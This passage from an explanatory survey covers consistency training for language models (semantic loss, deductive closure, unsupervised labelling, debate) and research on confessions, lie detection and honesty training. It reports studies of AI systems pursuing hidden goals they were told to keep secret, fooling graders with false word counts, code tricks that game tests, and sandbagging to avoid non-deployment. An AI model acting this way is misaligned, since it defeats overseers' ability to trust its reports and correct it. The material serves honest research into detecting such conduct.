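Neither method changes how the model itself answers. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) fine-tuned models to follow logical rules and called the resulting models LoCo-LMs. The training loss they used comes from *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) and works for any rule built from "not", "and", "or" and "if".

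To calculate the loss, we list every combination of truth values, add up the probabilities of those that satisfy the rule, and take the negative logarithm of the sum. Suppose the model gives A, "a daffodil is a flower", a probability of 0.9 and B, "a daffodil is mortal", a probability of 0.4. The table shows the combinations for "if A then B".

| A | B | Probability | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
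| true | true | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | yes |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | no |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | yes |

The three acceptable combinations have a total probability of 0.46. Since only the second row breaks the rule, the loss simplifies to

−ln[1 − p(A)(1 − p(B))],

which is about 0.78 here. Raising p(B) to 0.9 lowers it to about 0.09. But the model could reduce the loss even further by lowering p(A) to 0.1, in effect unlearning that a daffodil is a flower.

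Training on the rule alone can make a model less accurate, so *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) adds known facts to the rule. If A is a known fact, only the first row of the table is acceptable, and the loss becomes −ln[p(A)p(B)].

| p(A) | p(B) | Loss for the rule alone | Loss for the rule and the fact A |
|---|---|---|---|
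| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 3.22 |

With the added fact, giving up A becomes the worst option instead of the best.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that A and B are independent, which Calanzone and colleagues acknowledge can bias what the model learns. Suppose A and B are the same claim in different words, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. These probabilities are consistent and allow no Dutch book, but the loss for "if A then B" is still −ln 0.75, or about 0.29. It reaches zero only if p(A) is 0 or p(B) is 1. The training therefore pushes a model towards certainty even when uncertainty is justified.

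In their first test, Calanzone and colleagues trained Macaw-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, on claims about seven animals and plants, then tested it on claims about 85. Only about 10% of the claims were true, so they measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if the model accepts most of the true claims and few false ones.

| Method | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency with "if" rules |
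|---|---|---|
| no further training | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| fine-tuning on facts alone | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| LoCo training on the same facts and the rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Fine-tuning on facts alone did badly because the model learned to call nearly everything false. When trained on 75% of a larger set of facts, it reached an F1 of 0.97 and a consistency of 0.98, about the same as LoCo training. The rules therefore helped most when there were few facts to learn from. The trained model also finished the test faster than ConCoRD, in about 2,400 seconds instead of 3,700.

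Calanzone and colleagues then compared different rules on Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023. The "if" and "not" columns show how well the model's answers agreed with one another, and the last column averages six measures.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy (F1) | "If" | "Not" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | none | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-70B | none | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
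| Llama-2-7B | facts alone | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | "not" rule | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-7B | facts and "if" rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-7B | facts and both kinds of rule | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The model trained on "if" was nearly perfect on that rule but much worse than before on negation, giving the same answer to a claim and its negation 99% of the time. Training on both kinds of rule gave the best average but lowered accuracy from 0.98 to 0.75. The same combined training raised the average for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, from 0.52 to 0.78.

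Some of the improvement carried over to new material. Without further training, the Llama 2 models trained on "if" rules were also more consistent on 302 trees of linked implications from another dataset. In a separate experiment, the model was trained on facts about six broad categories, such as dogs and cars, and its average score on 432 narrower ones rose from 0.53 to 0.65. But its consistency on rules of the form "if not B, then not A" fell from 0.84 to 0.59, even though these are logically equivalent to "if A, then B".

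The rules can also be wrong. "If X is a bird, then X can fly" is false for penguins, so a model that follows it perfectly will make mistakes. Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on incorrect rules can make a model less consistent and less fluent.

### Training on what follows from a claim

Models can also generate their own training examples. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) observe that ordinary training leads a model to assign higher probability to the statements in the training text, but not necessarily to their consequences. They therefore have the model write out some of those consequences, then train it on them.

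Given a starting claim, the model writes statements that follow from it or contradict it. It then estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and a program finds the most probable set of truth values that contains no contradiction. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on those truth values.

For example, a model might give these probabilities:

- "Country music originated in the United Kingdom" (the starting claim): 0.6
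- "The first country musicians lived in the United Kingdom" (an implication): 0.3
- "Country music originated in the United States" (a contradiction): 0.8

If the starting claim is true, the implication must be true and the contradiction false, so the set has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the starting claim is false, the other two can have any values. The most probable combination is then a false implication and a true contradiction, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The program therefore labels the starting claim false, although the model had given it a 0.6 probability of being true.

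Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B. On a set of claims about people, places and other entities, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.5% without outside labels. Accuracy was 77.5% when the researchers skipped the step that removes contradictions. Training on the starting claims alone gave 80.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from the full method, so it is uncertain how much the generated implications contributed.

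The paper also used 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". The first, second and last rows of the table are from the paper. The other two rows follow from them, because a model that gives both claims in a pair the same label is right about exactly one.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
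| both labels correct | 36.8% | 49.6% |
| both claims labelled true | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| both claims labelled false | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| both labels wrong | 10.4% | 3.6% |
| accuracy | 63.2% | 73.0% |

The share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims fell by 15 percentage points, and the share in which it rejected both rose by 9. Rejecting both can be consistent, but part of the apparent gain in consistency came from a greater tendency to answer "false".

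Deductive closure training helped more when used to teach the model new facts. After fine-tuning on ten invented facts, Llama-2-7B answered 0.7% of questions about their consequences correctly. The best version of deductive closure training raised this to 41.7%. With 1,000 new facts, the scores were 4.1% for fine-tuning and 15.4% for deductive closure training.

A simpler test used facts about celebrities and their parents. A model that learns "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" should be able to answer who Karen Lawrence's child is. Ordinary fine-tuning produced correct answers to only 2.2% of such reversed questions, compared with 48.3% for the new method. Accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. On two other sets, which paired people with descriptions, accuracy on the reversed questions stayed below 16%.

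### Documents that deny a claim

Training on a document can also teach a model the opposite of what the document says. *Negation Neglect* (May 2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger and newer model than Llama-2-7B, on documents that presented a claim but flagged it as false.

| Training documents | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| before training | 2.5% |
| documents that flagged the claim as false | 88.6% |
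| the same kind of documents without the flags | 92.4% |

The documents raised belief by 89.9 percentage points without warning flags and by 86.1 points with them, so the flags removed only about 4% of the effect.

When the documents were in its prompt, the model interpreted the warnings correctly and identified the claim as false. It also mostly learned that the claim was false when the denial was part of the claim itself, as in "X did not happen".

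The way models learn from text could plausibly explain this. During training, a model adjusts its weights to predict each word from the words before it. A document might begin with "The following report is false" and then describe an event in detail. The model can predict the details well by learning that the event happened, without being penalized on the later words for doing so. In "X did not happen", however, it must predict "not" as part of the statement. The model can still use the warning when it reads the document in a prompt, because the prompt contains both the warning and the claim.

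This explanation fits both results, but the figures don't prove it. A model that learned only that a false report described the event would predict the same words equally well. Some further tendency must therefore lead the model to learn the simpler claim that the event happened.

The result matters for consistency training because such training needs false claims as well as true ones. Akyürek and colleagues generally trained only on statements that their program had labelled true. When they did use false statements, in the fact-checking test, they turned each one into a question about whether it was true, with "False" as the answer. The model then had to produce the denial itself, which a warning at the top of a document doesn't require.

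### Labels that fit together

A model can also label a whole set of examples so that the labels make sense together, then train on them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this without any correct answers from people. They score each set of labels by

U = αP − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. I counts contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same maths problem. The number α sets the balance between them.

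The method labels examples gradually, because trying every possible set of labels would take far too long. It starts with about eight examples, labels them at random, and adds others one at a time. After each addition, it looks for contradictions and repairs them. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if it falls, so that it doesn't get stuck with early mistakes. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy dropped only moderately.

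The table compares models fine-tuned on these labels with models fine-tuned on human labels or the benchmark's answer key. It also includes Burns and colleagues' probes, which look for a truth direction using only the consistency between a claim and its negation. The models were base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for the maths task and 70 billion for the other two.

| Task | Fitted labels | Supplied labels | Burns and colleagues' probes |
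|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (people) | 53.0% |

On the first two tasks, the fitted labels were nearly as good as correct ones. Wen and colleagues suspected an error at first and ran several checks, including an independent replication with another model and different code.

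Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability contributed most to the method's results, and that the logical rules mainly stopped it from giving every example the same label. On the comparison of responses, the rules were essential because this almost always happened without them. On the question about misconceptions, removing the rules made the results only moderately worse.

Requiring labels to be predictable from one another may also enforce looser consistency that is hard to write down as rules. If a model judges that one claim makes another more likely, labels that reflect this will be easier to predict. This requirement also explains why the probes did worse. Many properties reverse under negation, but fewer let a model predict all the labels from one another.

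Wen and colleagues also used the method to improve Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. They trained a reward model on fitted labels, then used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

### One objective for sets of answers

These methods all evaluate a model's answers together. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* that this should become a standard part of training. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect inconsistencies between answers.

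Their general objective uses a function φ that scores a set of questions and answers:

E[φ(x₁, ..., xₙ, y₁, ..., yₙ)].

Here x₁ to xₙ are related questions, y₁ to yₙ are the model's answers, and E is the average over the answers it might give. In the simplest case, φ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training adjusts the model to make the average value of φ as high as possible.

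Different choices of φ cover paraphrases, negations and other relations between questions. For example, if a user's opinion is irrelevant to a question, changing the opinion shouldn't change the answer.

A model might accept P 80% of the time and "not P" 35% of the time, answering each independently. It would then accept both 28% of the time and reject both 13% of the time, for an average score of −0.41. If it accepted "not P" only 20% of the time, its two probabilities would sum to 1, but the average would still be −0.32. The score reaches 0 only if the model always accepts one claim and always rejects the other. Like the LoCo loss, this version rewards certainty as well as consistency. A researcher who wants the model to express doubt should apply φ to its stated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers.

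Pres and colleagues distinguish two levels of comparison. At the instance level, φ compares answers to ordinary questions, as in all these examples. At the meta level, it compares a model's behaviour with the model's own description of that behaviour. If the description puts the model's accuracy on maths questions at about 70%, for instance, researchers can compare that figure with its measured accuracy. Training can then change either the description or the behaviour to match the other.

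Checking that figure of 70% requires an answer key, but many other comparisons don't. For example, testing a model's claim that it would refuse a request requires only observing what it does. Comparisons at the instance level can therefore reveal contradictions among claims about the world, and those at the meta level can reveal a model's false claims about itself.

A model can also score well by never committing to anything. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining φ with an ordinary training objective that rewards correct or helpful answers, or limiting how far training can move the model from its earlier behaviour. They wrote a position paper, so support for a single objective still comes mainly from studies of particular kinds of consistency.

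### Debate about claims nobody can check in full

All these objectives need someone or something to judge the answers. Judging is difficult for a claim of the form "for every x there is a y", because a full check may require looking at every pair. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training models through debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner.

Take the claim that every country in the European Union has a city with more than 100,000 people. A challenger tries to refute it by choosing a country, and a defender answers by naming a city there. If the challenger chooses Germany, the defender can name Berlin and win. If the challenger chooses Malta, the defender has no good reply, because no Maltese city is that large. To decide who won, a judge only has to look up the population of one city.

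The same game works for other compound claims, using the rules from the first section. For "A and B", the challenger chooses which part to dispute. For "A or B", the defender chooses which part to support. For "not A", the players swap roles and continue with A. Each move removes one connective or quantifier, until the judge has a single atomic claim to assess. If both players play optimally, the original claim's defender wins exactly when that claim is true.

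The larger the claim, the more checking the debate avoids. With 1,000 choices for x and 1,000 for y, there are a million pairs, but the judge checks only one. Rewarding the winner would give the challenger a reason to look for exceptions and the defender a reason to find good replies, so the debates could train a model on claims that have no answer key.

A single debate is weak evidence, however, unless the players are skilled. Suppose a claim fails for only one of 1,000 values of x, and the challenger chooses at random. After 100 debates, the chance that the exception has never come up is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In that case, the defender would have won every time, and the training would have rewarded a false claim. The defender can also lose when the claim is true, by failing to find the right y.

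Experiments support debate in simpler settings. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, two models debated questions about stories that the judge had not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88% and that of model judges from 48% to 76%. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) lists debate among the methods that have matched training on correct answers. But each question in Khan and colleagues' study had two possible answers, and the debaters used quotations from the story as evidence. The results don't show that a model can find the one x that refutes a general claim.

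### Consistent but wrong

The main objection to consistency training is that it could make a model consistently wrong. Logic alone can't prevent this. Twenty logically independent atomic claims can be labelled true or false in 2²⁰ (about a million) ways. Every labelling is consistent, but only one matches the facts. The rules for connectives and truth predicates extend each labelling to every compound claim built from the 20.

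Wen and colleagues asked five human annotators to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. Llama models fine-tuned on the fitted labels reached about 80% accuracy.

In the experiments, making models more consistent usually made them more accurate too. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose three claims must be all true or all false, and a model judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others. If it settles disagreements by majority, it is right about all three with probability

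3p² − 2p³.

Removing contradictions raises accuracy from p = 0.7 to 0.78, but lowers it from p = 0.4 to 0.35. If the three errors have a common cause, such as a widespread misconception, the model will make them together. Then there is no contradiction to remove, and accuracy stays at p.

Akyürek and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified version of their method. Suppose the model's answer to a starting question is right at least 80% of the time, and its answer to a related question is right 50% of the time. Training improves the second answer if seeing a correct answer to the first would raise its accuracy, on average, to at least 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The method therefore depends on the model already having enough correct and connected knowledge.

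Pretraining is thus one way a model's judgements can be tied to the facts. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* gives a general account of methods such as debate and fitted labels. It treats a set of answers as coherent if the pretrained model assigns them a high joint probability, and it shows that self-improvement succeeds when that model closely approximates the process that generates the data. The high score on common misconceptions suggests that Llama 3.1 70B could often tell a misconception from the truth, although its training data contained plenty of both.

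This link fails when the right answer depends on something the model has no reason to consider. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, then asked Llama 70B to label which of two poems was better. The fitted labels did no better than guessing, because the model didn't associate mentioning the sun with being a good poem.

Other methods use outside information. LoCo training includes known facts, and deductive closure training can start from trusted documents. In debate, the judge checks the atomic claim at the end. In the example with 20 unconnected claims, each known fact halves the number of possible labellings. But outside information only helps if it is correct. Akyürek and colleagues warn that someone could use deductive closure training to teach a model false claims that are consistent with each other, which would make its misinformation harder to spot.

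Consistency training can also worsen a model's existing flaws. Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which such training increased sycophancy in models built for the experiment. If a model agrees with users in most of its answers, the easiest way to make the answers consistent may be to agree every time.

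## Can a model be trained to speak truthfully about its own answers?

Training can make models report their own faults much more often, even in situations unlike the ones they were trained on. People can check a report of what a model did much more easily than a report of what it believed or why it acted as it did.

Suppose a model answers "Rome is in Spain" and then adds "My last answer was true." The second claim is one truth level above the first. By the T-schema, it is true only if Rome is in Spain, so it is also false. If the model instead adds "I followed the instructions," that is also a claim about its answer, but it contains no truth predicate and is true only if the answer did what the instructions asked.

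| Self-report | What settles it |
|---|---|
| My last answer was true. | the facts that the answer was about |
| I followed the instructions. | the instructions and the text of the answer |
| I will refuse requests like this one. | the model's later behaviour |
| I believed what I said. | the model's internal state |

### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own shortcomings. OpenAI tried it on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model from 2025. Training goes through these steps:

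1. The model answers a user's request. It earns a reward that depends on the answer's correctness, style, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer rather than the user, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists every explicit or implied instruction that the answer should have met. It states whether the answer met each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
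4. A second model, the judge, scores the confession for honesty alone. It considers whether the list is complete, whether the analysis is accurate, and whether the confession covers the uncertainties.
5. This score becomes the reward for the confession. It never changes the reward for the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the real counts were different. It then wrote in its confession that the letter had not met the requirement.

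The judge doesn't need an answer key showing whether the model followed each instruction. OpenAI points out that a developer who had one could penalize violations directly and would not need a confession.

### When admitting a fault pays

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might learn to admit its faults to a judge it could fool. They imagine a programming task on which an honest attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader 50% of the time. If passing the grader earns 1 point, training will favour the trick.

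Now the model must also report whether its code contains a trick. Suppose the judge accepts a false denial 50% of the time and a truthful admission 90% of the time, because the model can point to the line that contains the trick. The table gives the average rewards.

| Report after using the trick | Reward for the answer | Reward for the confession | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| denial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
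| admission, with separate rewards | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| admission, if it cancels the answer's reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the model gets more reward on average for admitting the fault than for denying it, as long as the judge accepts true admissions more often than false denials. If admitting the fault also lost the model its reward for the answer, denial would earn more in this case. The drawback of separate rewards is that the trick still earns more than an honest attempt. OpenAI accepts this and describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it.

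The argument assumes that it is easier to verify a true admission than to sustain a false denial. OpenAI tested this by having a weak judge, which was bad at counting words, grade both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model found ways to fool the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it admitted nearly all of its failures to follow the word limits.

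The balance of rewards matters too. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied small models that had to decide whether a Python function was correct. The answer "buggy" earned r points if the model also gave an input that exposed the bug. The answer "correct" earned b points without any check, so on a faulty function it was a bluff that always paid. If the model finds a working example with probability p, the honest answer pays more on average when

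p × r / b > 1.

Before this training, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder found a valid example in 73.5% of its attempts. The reward for exposing a bug therefore had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for bluffing.

The experiments, which also covered logic problems and grade-school maths, mostly agreed with this formula. Every run with a ratio above 1 ended with more than 20% honest answers. Just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved fast enough. On one set of logic problems with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with a real checker recovered, ending at 68–85% honest answers. Four other runs gave rewards at random, with the same expected reward at the start, and honesty collapsed in all of them because better answers did not increase the expected reward.

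Raising the reward for honesty further did not keep helping. At a ratio of 3, two code models labeled about half of the correct programs as buggy. These models were judging programs written by others, not their own answers, but a confession judge that rewards admissions too much could similarly produce false confessions.

### What the tests of confessions found

OpenAI tested its trained model on tasks designed to get it to scheme, cheat, break instructions or make up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in 4.4% of cases.

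The 4.4% figure depends on both how often the model broke instructions and how often it concealed or missed those violations. If the model had broken instructions in 80% of cases, it would have concealed or missed 5.5% of its violations, but if it had broken them in only 20%, that share would be 22%. A user therefore can't judge from this figure alone how far to trust a report of full compliance.

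Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its reports were already mostly right. When it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to state clearly that the behaviour had caused it to fail an objective, instead of saying it was unsure.

This improvement may come more from thoroughness than from honesty. OpenAI found that almost all the confessions that missed a fault did so because the model was genuinely confused, for example by ambiguous instructions, or had not noticed its mistake. If the untrained model was not lying in its reports either, there was little dishonesty for training to remove. A stronger test would be to start with a model that lies when asked about its conduct and check whether confession training stops it.

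Results worsened on one test, which measured sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, the trained model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. An auditor would most want to know that motive.

Reading a model's written reasoning is an alternative to asking for a confession. Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring program the confession, the reasoning, or both. The confession was often less useful than the reasoning, although several tests concerned the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing. Confessions also have a fixed form, so they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about. But OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model wrote no reasoning.

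### Correcting a model or giving it an honest channel

Such training might work in two ways. It can teach the model to tell the truth in replies where it would otherwise have lied. Or it can add a separate channel, such as a confession, in which training has rewarded only honesty. The hope is that the model will use all the information it has in that channel without carrying over its tendency to lie elsewhere.

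Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the model answered a school-level question, correctly or incorrectly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right.

The tests were very different from this training. In tasks of 20 to 150 turns, the prompt gave the model a hidden goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal secret. The researchers then asked about its objectives. The model never admitted to a hidden goal before training but nearly always did afterwards, revealing 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. It pursued the goals as successfully as before.

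Training a model to report honestly on its own answers seems to work well only when the model has some dishonesty to correct. GPT-4.1 already reported 99% of the school-level answers accurately, and training it on honest reports alone carried over poorly to hidden goals. The method worked well only when the researchers also trained the model to give the wrong answers itself. Training on those wrong answers without the honest reports lowered the accuracy of its reports to 72%, so the full method had dishonesty to correct.

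Li and colleagues also separated honesty from accuracy. They used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong, usually by giving the same answer. Training it to confirm the correct answers and reject its own wrong ones mostly eliminated the effect on hidden goals. Training it to report what it apparently believed, though false, restored much of the effect. Rewarding a model for judging its answers correctly can therefore teach it to contradict its own view, which is poor training in honesty.

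The result has another possible cause. To confess in these tests, the model had to disobey an instruction to keep the goal secret, and the training made it less obedient in general. When instructions from the developer and the user conflicted, it followed the developer's 61% of the time, down from 72%.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared correction against a separate channel. Their five tests used Claude models from 2025 or earlier. In two of them, ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave false answers under pressure or when a user seemed to have harmful intentions. The other three used models the researchers had trained to hide their maths ability, an encrypted instruction or a goal.

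The correction method fine-tuned each model on unrelated conversations in which the prompt encouraged deception but the reply was honest. The channel method trained models to be honest inside special tags, but it did no better than ordinary honesty training. Models sometimes lied inside the tags, and the training also made replies outside them more honest, so the tags did not reliably separate honest text from other text. The best method combined ordinary honesty training with a prompt asking for an honest reply, and raised the average share of honest answers to 65%.

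*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a stricter separation, in which the honest persona is stored in a small set of extra weights that stay off while the model writes its main answer. Training the persona therefore cannot change that answer. In confession training, both outputs come from the same weights, so learning to confess could still affect the answers even though the rewards are separate.

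A model that researchers trained to lie may be easier to correct than one that became dishonest through ordinary training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied Chinese models that censor political topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. These models sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge they usually withhold. The researchers wrote 90 questions and collected over 1,500 relevant facts from a model without this censorship.

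They then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on honest replies about other subjects. The table shows how much honesty training helped without any special prompts in each of the three studies.

| Study and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | admitting a hidden goal (F1 score) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Wang and colleagues, Claude models | honest answers, average of five tests | 27% | 52% |
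| Casademunt and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | relevant facts revealed over ten answers | 26% | 73% |

The measures differ too much to rank the methods, but each study tested the models on something the training did not cover. In the censorship study, the training data contained none of the withheld facts, so those facts must have come from the model's own knowledge.

Some of the gain came from disrupting the censorship rather than from teaching honesty. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the Qwen models more truthful, though honesty data worked better. Filling the prompt with 16 earlier questions and answers helped too. It also worked on three much larger models that the researchers did not fine-tune, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no technique removed every falsehood.

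### Checking the confession

A model's confession can itself be false. A user might ask "Was your confession true?" and then ask whether the reply was true. Each question moves up one truth level, but by the T-schema, each "yes" has the same truth value as the original confession. A model that lied in its confession can therefore keep answering "yes" and remain consistent.

Asking a model again helps only if the new question draws on different evidence or reduces the pressure to lie. When Casademunt and colleagues showed censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, the models judged the answers almost as well as an uncensored model did. Asking them directly whether their last response contained anything inaccurate was less reliable. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

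Wang and colleagues also asked models to judge whether transcripts of their own replies contained falsehoods. The average AUROC was 0.82, and it rose to 0.88 when a model with honesty training did the judging. In a test about hidden goals, telling the models that they had written the replies did not improve their judgments.

The regress stops when someone checks a fact outside the chain of reports. A program can count the words in a letter or test an input that supposedly exposes a bug, and these checks don't depend on the model's honesty. Many claims require an outside judge, and if that judge is another model, it can be wrong too. Its verdict is still useful if it can verify the evidence more easily than it could have found the fault on its own.

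When a model instead reports that it found no faults, the judge has to search the whole answer, which can be as hard as grading it without a confession. A model that learns which faults judges overlook could leave them out of its confession without being penalized. Confession training therefore looks most promising for faults that are easy to demonstrate once someone points them out.

When a model reports its beliefs, there may be no outside fact to check the report against. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that testing a lie detector requires examples in which the model is known to believe the opposite of what it says, but that showing what it believes is already a form of lie detection. They therefore trained 13 versions of Qwen models with 27 billion parameters whose written reasoning mentioned facts that their answers denied. One version, for instance, reasoned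 that the user was female but denied having any information about the user's gender.

Three lie detectors that used internal activations or answer probabilities typically reached balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 when ordinary models were prompted to lie. On the 13 trained models, the detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie, which favoured this method. The researchers concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

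Models can also make false confessions. The Claude model that Wang and colleagues trained to hide its maths ability called its wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time in later turns, but it also called 40% of its correct solutions wrong. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a control model with no implanted fault confessed to specific, alarming goals that nobody had given it, and the details depended largely on the question.

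Even a low rate of false confessions matters when real faults are rare. Suppose one model in 100 has a hidden goal, and 98% of those models confess when questioned, as do 1% of the others. Among 10,000 models, 98 would confess truthfully and 99 falsely, so about half the confessions would be false.

A model's silence about a hidden behaviour is also weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, because training can teach a model to resist questioning. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that models admitted their hidden behaviours less often after such training.

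### Answers that change what they describe

Some self-reports affect whether they are true. An example is the answer to "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" when the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", read literally as predictions. The table compares this question with one that differs by one word.

| Question | Answer "yes" | Answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Will your answer to this question be "no"? | false, because the answer was "yes" | false, because the answer was "no" |
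| Will your answer to this question be "yes"? | true, because the answer was "yes" | true, because the answer was not "yes" |

Whether the model says "yes" or "no", giving that answer makes it false for the "no" question and true for the "yes" question. Neither question is paradoxical in the way the liar sentence is, because anyone else can answer it correctly once the model has replied, as with Jansma's sentence about the probe.

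The model can also avoid the trap if it is allowed a longer answer, such as "Neither 'yes' nor 'no' would be a true answer from me," which is true. If a test accepts only "yes" or "no", every model would get the "no" question wrong, however it was trained. Including the "yes" question would give every model credit, whatever it knew about itself.

A model can also make more ordinary claims about its own answers true by changing how it answers. It can make "This reply has fewer than 50 words" true by stopping early, or "I will get the next question wrong" true by answering badly on purpose. Such claims may be accurate without showing any self-knowledge.

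Forecasts about the world can also affect the outcomes they predict, and ordinary scoring rules then stop rewarding honesty. Suppose a model publishes the probability p that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. The forecast alarms some customers, so the real probability becomes 0.1 + 0.6p. The table gives the expected Brier score, where lower is better.

| Published forecast | Real probability | Expected Brier score |
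|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.138 |
| 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.250 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.300 |

The only accurate forecast of a bank run is 25%, but a forecast of 0% gets the best Brier score because reassuring customers makes a run less likely and the outcome easier to predict. If the forecast couldn't influence customers, the model would get the best score by stating the real probability.

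One remedy is to adjust the forecast in rounds. In each round, the forecaster publishes the probability that resulted from the last published forecast. Starting from 0%, the forecasts would be 10%, 16%, then 19.6%, approaching 25%. The distance from 25% shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each time. If customers reacted more strongly, the forecasts could move away from the accurate value instead. Scoring forecasts that stay secret until the outcome is known also removes the incentive, but a secret forecast doesn't show what would happen after publication.

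An accurate public forecast always exists if the real probability changes smoothly with the forecast. When the forecast is 0%, the real probability can't be lower, and when the forecast is 100%, it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some point in that range. If people's reactions change suddenly, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose drivers avoided a road whenever its forecast chance of congestion was at least 50% and filled it otherwise. Every forecast would then be wrong, because any forecast below 50% would cause congestion and any other would prevent it. There can also be several accurate forecasts with different consequences, and then accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish.

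A model's predictions of its own performance raise the same difficulty. Pres and colleagues describe a match between a model's predicted and measured accuracy. If training rewarded only that match, a model that predicted 0% and then failed on purpose would earn at least as much reward as one that predicted 70% and succeeded 70% of the time. This is another reason to reward correct answers too.

### What models know about themselves

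A model can make many accurate confessions without introspection. For example, it can find a missed word limit by rereading its answer, as any outside reader could. Li and colleagues placed the hidden goals in the prompt, where the model could read them too. Their fine-tuned model still revealed many of the hidden goals, though less reliably, when they gave it the record of a task the original GPT-4.1 had carried out.

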